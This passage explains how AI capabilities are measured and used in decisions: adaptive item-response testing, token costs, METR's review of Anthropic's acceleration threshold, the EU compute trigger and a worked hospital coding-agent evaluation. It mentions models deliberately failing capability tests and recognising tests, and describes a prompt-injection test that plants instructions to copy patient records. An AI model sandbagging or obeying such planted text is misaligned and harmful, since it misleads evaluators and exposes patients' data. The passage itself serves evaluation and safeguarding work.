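P = σ(α × (θ_g + K_1θ_1 + K_2θ_2 + K_3θ_3 − δ))

P is the chance of a correct answer. The main addition is θ_g, a general ability that affects performance on every item. K_1 to K_3 are the item's loadings on three further abilities, δ is its difficulty and α is its slope.

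With a single ability, the most useful item is the one with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer narrows the estimate:

I = α² × P × (1 − P)

For an item with a slope of 1, the Fisher information is 0.25 if the model has a 50% chance of success and 0.09 if it has a 90% chance. Almost three of the easier items are therefore needed to provide as much information as one of the harder ones. With several abilities, the calculation also depends on which ones the item tests. Krumdick and colleagues therefore choose the item that should most reduce the uncertainty in their predictions for the tasks they care about. After each answer, they update the model's estimated abilities and choose again.

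After 16 items, the predicted scores on 112 other tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 items, the average error was still between 5 and 6 points, so the extra items helped little. With about 1,000 items, a simpler method that fitted a separate regression for each task did better.

Items also differ greatly in cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use. If a difficult item has an information value of 0.25 and uses 6,000 tokens, while an easier one has a value of 0.09 and uses 100, the easier item provides more than 20 times as much information per token. Choosing items by this ratio cut the tokens needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing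 the cheapest items did not work, because many are uninformative.

The 112 tasks were new to the model under test, but the method already had data on them because the other 55 models had answered their items. A hospital has no such record for its private repairs. It could build one by running several models on them, or it could rate the repairs' demands as Zhou and colleagues do. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results hold for them too.

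An average error of 7 points is small for ranking models but can be large for a decision about reliability. If the method predicts a success rate of 95% and the true rate is 88%, the agent fails 12 times in 100 attempts instead of the predicted 5.

### Fixing the budget and counting the cost

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined a general scale with strict test conditions in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. According to Costa, it estimated capability with item response theory, fixed the harness and token budget, included held-out tasks, and reported what the work cost from start to finish.

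Costa describes CAISI's budgets as weighted-token budgets. Weighting matters because models use tokens differently, and producing text usually costs more than reading it. Krumdick and colleagues count a token that a model reads as half a token that it writes. At that weight, an agent that reads 1.6 million tokens of code and writes 200,000 uses 1 million weighted tokens, the same as an agent that reads 400,000 and writes 800,000.

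Reporting cost alongside success can change which model looks better. Suppose model A solves 60% of the hospital's tasks at $2 an attempt and model B solves 75% at $6 an attempt. A costs $3.33 per solved task and B costs $8. But if a programmer also spends $30 worth of time clearing up after each failure, those figures rise to $23.33 for A and $18 for B.

CAISI's harness may differ from the one the hospital will use, so its results are better for comparing models than for predicting how a particular product will perform. Outsiders also cannot check whether held-out tasks are sound.

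### A portfolio instead of a total

Costa would go further and keep several kinds of measurement apart. After reviewing 56 sources, Costa identified 16 directions for measurement and concluded that none could replace the others. Google DeepMind's profile of ten cognitive faculties also avoids a total, but all ten describe abilities. Costa's portfolio includes costs, effects on real work and what happens after release as well:

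| Part of the portfolio | Examples | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Training compute, price, energy, results at different token budgets | Whether a larger budget would improve the repairs enough to justify the price |
| Behaviour | Ability profiles, success over repeated attempts, long tasks | Which kinds of repair the agent does consistently |
| Validity | Several tests of the same ability, human results under matched conditions | Whether the agent really does better than the hospital's programmers |
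| Risk and use | Tests of dangerous abilities, field experiments, monitoring after release | Whether the agent causes harm or saves time in practice |

Costa rated each direction from 0 to 3 on five properties, including how well evaluators control the test conditions and how well the results apply outside the test. Records of which answers people prefer cover a long period but depend heavily on how the comparison works. Field experiments are much closer to real use, but their results are hard to attribute to one model. The ratings are a guide to these trade-offs rather than a measurement, because they are Costa's own judgments from the literature.

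Costa also lists nine requirements for better evidence. One is a sentinel panel, a fixed group of open-weight models that evaluators test repeatedly. If these unchanged models' scores rise, the test must have changed. Another is an elicitation envelope, which records the range of results across different prompts, tools and budgets. A third is a curve of success against task length, which would show the hospital how quickly the agent becomes unreliable as repairs get longer.

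The proposal is about forecasting, and a buyer who received all 16 kinds of measurement would still have to decide which ones mattered. A hospital might reject an agent over one serious privacy failure, while a games company might accept ten such failures in exchange for faster work. A portfolio lets the buyer make that choice, which the weights in an index would fix in advance.

### When a general index triggers a safety rule

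General measures already influence decisions about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and its current version took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

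Checking the first condition requires a measure of overall capability. Anthropic uses the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, and the calculation compares two slopes:

acceleration = AECI points gained per year recently / AECI points gained per year before

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined this figure at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it includes values clearly below the threshold and well above it.

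The choice of method matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

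The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude there had been a single jump with the first Mythos model and no change in pace.

A ratio of slopes is also valid only if a point on the index represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes for the ECI. If a point near the top represented only three-quarters as much improvement as one lower down, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 would really be about 1.4. This assumption makes little difference to a ranking, but it could affect whether a company is found to have crossed its own safety threshold.

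METR considered more than the index. It judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than the evidence, much of which concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

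For the second condition, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Drawing a conclusion about researchers' labour from the slope of an index requires several more assumptions. Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the growth, and the rate of progress then doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Cotra also assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so tripling the rate with the same computing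 power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Doubling it would take four times as much. Because the easiest discoveries go first, Cotra's best guess for the current labour multiple is about ten. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

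Small differences near a threshold can also affect what a company tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's later interval is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

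On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. The rule also allows a decision based on expectations, so Anthropic did not have to wait for the interval to narrow. This is sensible because the announcement is meant as a warning, and a warning is of little use after the event.

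### Computing power as a proxy for capability

The European Union's AI Act has a simpler trigger. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Since no agreed test of this exists, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

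C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the line.

A model above the threshold is not banned, but its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, and may consider benchmark results and the number of users when it decides.

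Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so the rule can take effect before anyone has tested the model. Pretraining loss would be available only later, but it would reflect how well the training had worked. Compute measures an input, and the same amount produces more capability as algorithms improve. If algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that once required 10^25 operations could be matched after three years by one trained with 1.25 × 10^24, which the presumption would not cover. A model just over the threshold may be far less capable than the leading models and still face the extra duties. The Commission can change the threshold, but choosing a new one requires someone to judge capability.

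Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model meets the compute threshold. In Costa's audit, 19 of 27 closed models had no public estimate of training compute, including all those from 2026. The threshold works best for deciding which developers must do further tests. It doesn't help the hospital, because a model's training compute is the same whether it writes the newsletter or changes drug orders. The Act addresses that difference with separate rules based on how people use a system.

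### Safe because it is not capable enough

A developer may want to show that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, which is a different task from showing that it is good at something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind in its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. Later claims concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

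Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted it but did not.

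If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, evaluators need an upper bound on those abilities. Most benchmarks provide something closer to a lower bound, since a model that fails might have succeeded under better conditions or might have failed on purpose. Anthropic lists both stronger covert capabilities and more frequent test recognition than it believes its models have as possibilities that limit its argument. Evaluators therefore have to try hard to make the model succeed, for example by giving it large budgets and training it briefly on the dangerous task. They also need tasks that the best models still fail. METR ran out of these when it tested Claude Mythos 5, and could not set an upper limit.

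An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also holds only for a limited time. If a model would need to gain 10 points on some scale of covert ability to become dangerous, and the estimate could be wrong by 3 points, the safe margin is 7 points. If new models improve by 14 points a year, that margin lasts six months, and at twice that pace it lasts three. Anthropic warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, so the margin could disappear even sooner. The faster capabilities improve, the more often a developer must repeat the tests, or the more it must rely on safeguards that would hold against a more capable model.

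### What a report on the hospital's agent should state

The hospital's risks are more ordinary, but its report needs the same care about what the tests do and don't cover. Suppose the agent will repair faults in four kinds of software, and a programmer will review every change before it goes live. The evaluators take 400 real faults from the past two years and give the agent the code as it was before each repair. Two of the hospital's programmers judge each result independently, and a third settles disagreements.

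The report should first describe exactly what the evaluators tested:

- the model's name and version, and the date of the test
- the harness, including the prompts, the memory settings and the hospital's test software
- the agent's permissions, here a copy of the code and a database of fictitious patients, with no internet access
- the limits on each attempt, here 2 million tokens and 45 minutes
- the way the evaluators chose the faults, and any they left out

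The results might look like this:

| Kind of software | Faults | Acceptable repairs | 95% interval | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and displays | 150 | 141 (94%) | 89–97% | 2 |
| Laboratory results | 150 | 120 (80%) | 73–86% | 9 |
| Drug orders | 60 | 39 (65%) | 52–76% | 5 |
| Database structure | 40 | 18 (45%) | 31–60% | 4 |
| **Total** | **400** | **318 (80%)** | **75–83%** | **20** |

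A hidden error is a faulty repair that passes the hospital's automatic tests, so the programmers find it only by inspecting the repair. In the other 62 failures, the automatic tests caught the fault or the agent gave up and asked for help. These failures waste time but are much less dangerous than hidden errors. The overall success rate of 80% doesn't show this difference or the wide gap between reports and databases.

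If the agent makes 200 changes a month in these proportions, about ten will contain hidden errors. If reviewers catch 80% of those, two a month will reach the live system. The 80% is a guess until someone measures it, perhaps by planting known errors among the changes and counting how many the reviewers find. Reviewers may also become less careful after weeks of mostly correct work. The hospital's programmers make mistakes too, so the evaluators should have the same judges inspect a sample of human repairs.

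The evaluators should test the agent on some faults several times. An agent that always repairs the same 80% of faults is easier to work with than one that repairs any given fault 80% of the time, because staff can learn which jobs to give it. Rating the 400 faults on Zhou and colleagues' scales could help explain the pattern of failures. If most failures are on tasks that demand unusual medical knowledge, better documentation might help.

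Dangerous actions need separate tests, because they are rare and a good average can't make up for them. Suppose the evaluators hide malicious instructions in 300 fault descriptions, telling the agent to copy patient records to another folder, and it never does. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the true rate could still be as high as that. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even that result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Denying the agent access to real records is usually easier, and it means the hospital's safety does not depend on a perfect test result.

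The report should also list the conditions nobody tested. The evaluators might not have tested the agent during a system failure, when staff are in a hurry and some data is missing. They might also not have tested it on software from an outside supplier, or while another agent was changing the same files. A new version of the model, wider permissions or a different harness would also put the agent outside the tested conditions. The evaluators could state in advance which of these changes would require another test.

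Based on these results, the hospital might let the agent repair reports and displays, try it under supervision on laboratory results, and keep it away from drug orders and database structure. Neither an ECI score nor a time horizon could have supported that decision.

### Whether this costs too much and takes too long

This kind of testing is expensive. If judging a repair takes a total of 20 minutes of programmers' time, judging 400 repairs takes about 133 hours, which costs $12,000 at $90 an hour. Running the agent at $3 an attempt adds $1,200, for a total of $13,200. Suppose two hidden errors reach the live system each month, and each costs $5,000 to find and repair. Drug orders and database changes account for nine of the 20 hidden errors, so keeping the agent out of those areas would save about $4,500 of the $10,000 monthly cost. The savings would cover the cost of the test in about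 three months, even without counting any harm to patients. However, the hospital would lose the useful repairs the agent would have made in those areas. A small clinic with five changes a month could not justify the same expense, but several clinics with the same software could share one test.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for over eleven weeks, and it dealt with one question at one company. If a supplier replaces its model every two months and the hospital needs six weeks to test it, each approval will soon be out of date. Delay is also harmful because faults stay in the software while the evaluators work.

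Testing in stages can save much of that time. An adaptive test of a few dozen items can eliminate weak candidates in an afternoon. The evaluators can then test the agent on 50 of the hospital's faults and stop if it is clearly unsuitable. For a new version of an agent already in use, they can repeat the same tests and have people inspect only the repairs that differ. The agent can also work alongside staff for a month, proposing changes that nobody installs. This produces evidence from current work without putting patients at risk.

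These savings are much smaller for rare failures. Adaptive testing uses correlations between tasks to skip redundant questions, but an error that occurs once in a thousand repairs may have little to do with general ability. Finding it takes many trials or long monitoring. The hospital can reasonably accept a quick test for changes that staff can inspect and undo in minutes. The case for a quick test is weakest for drug orders, because an order that reaches a patient can't be undone.
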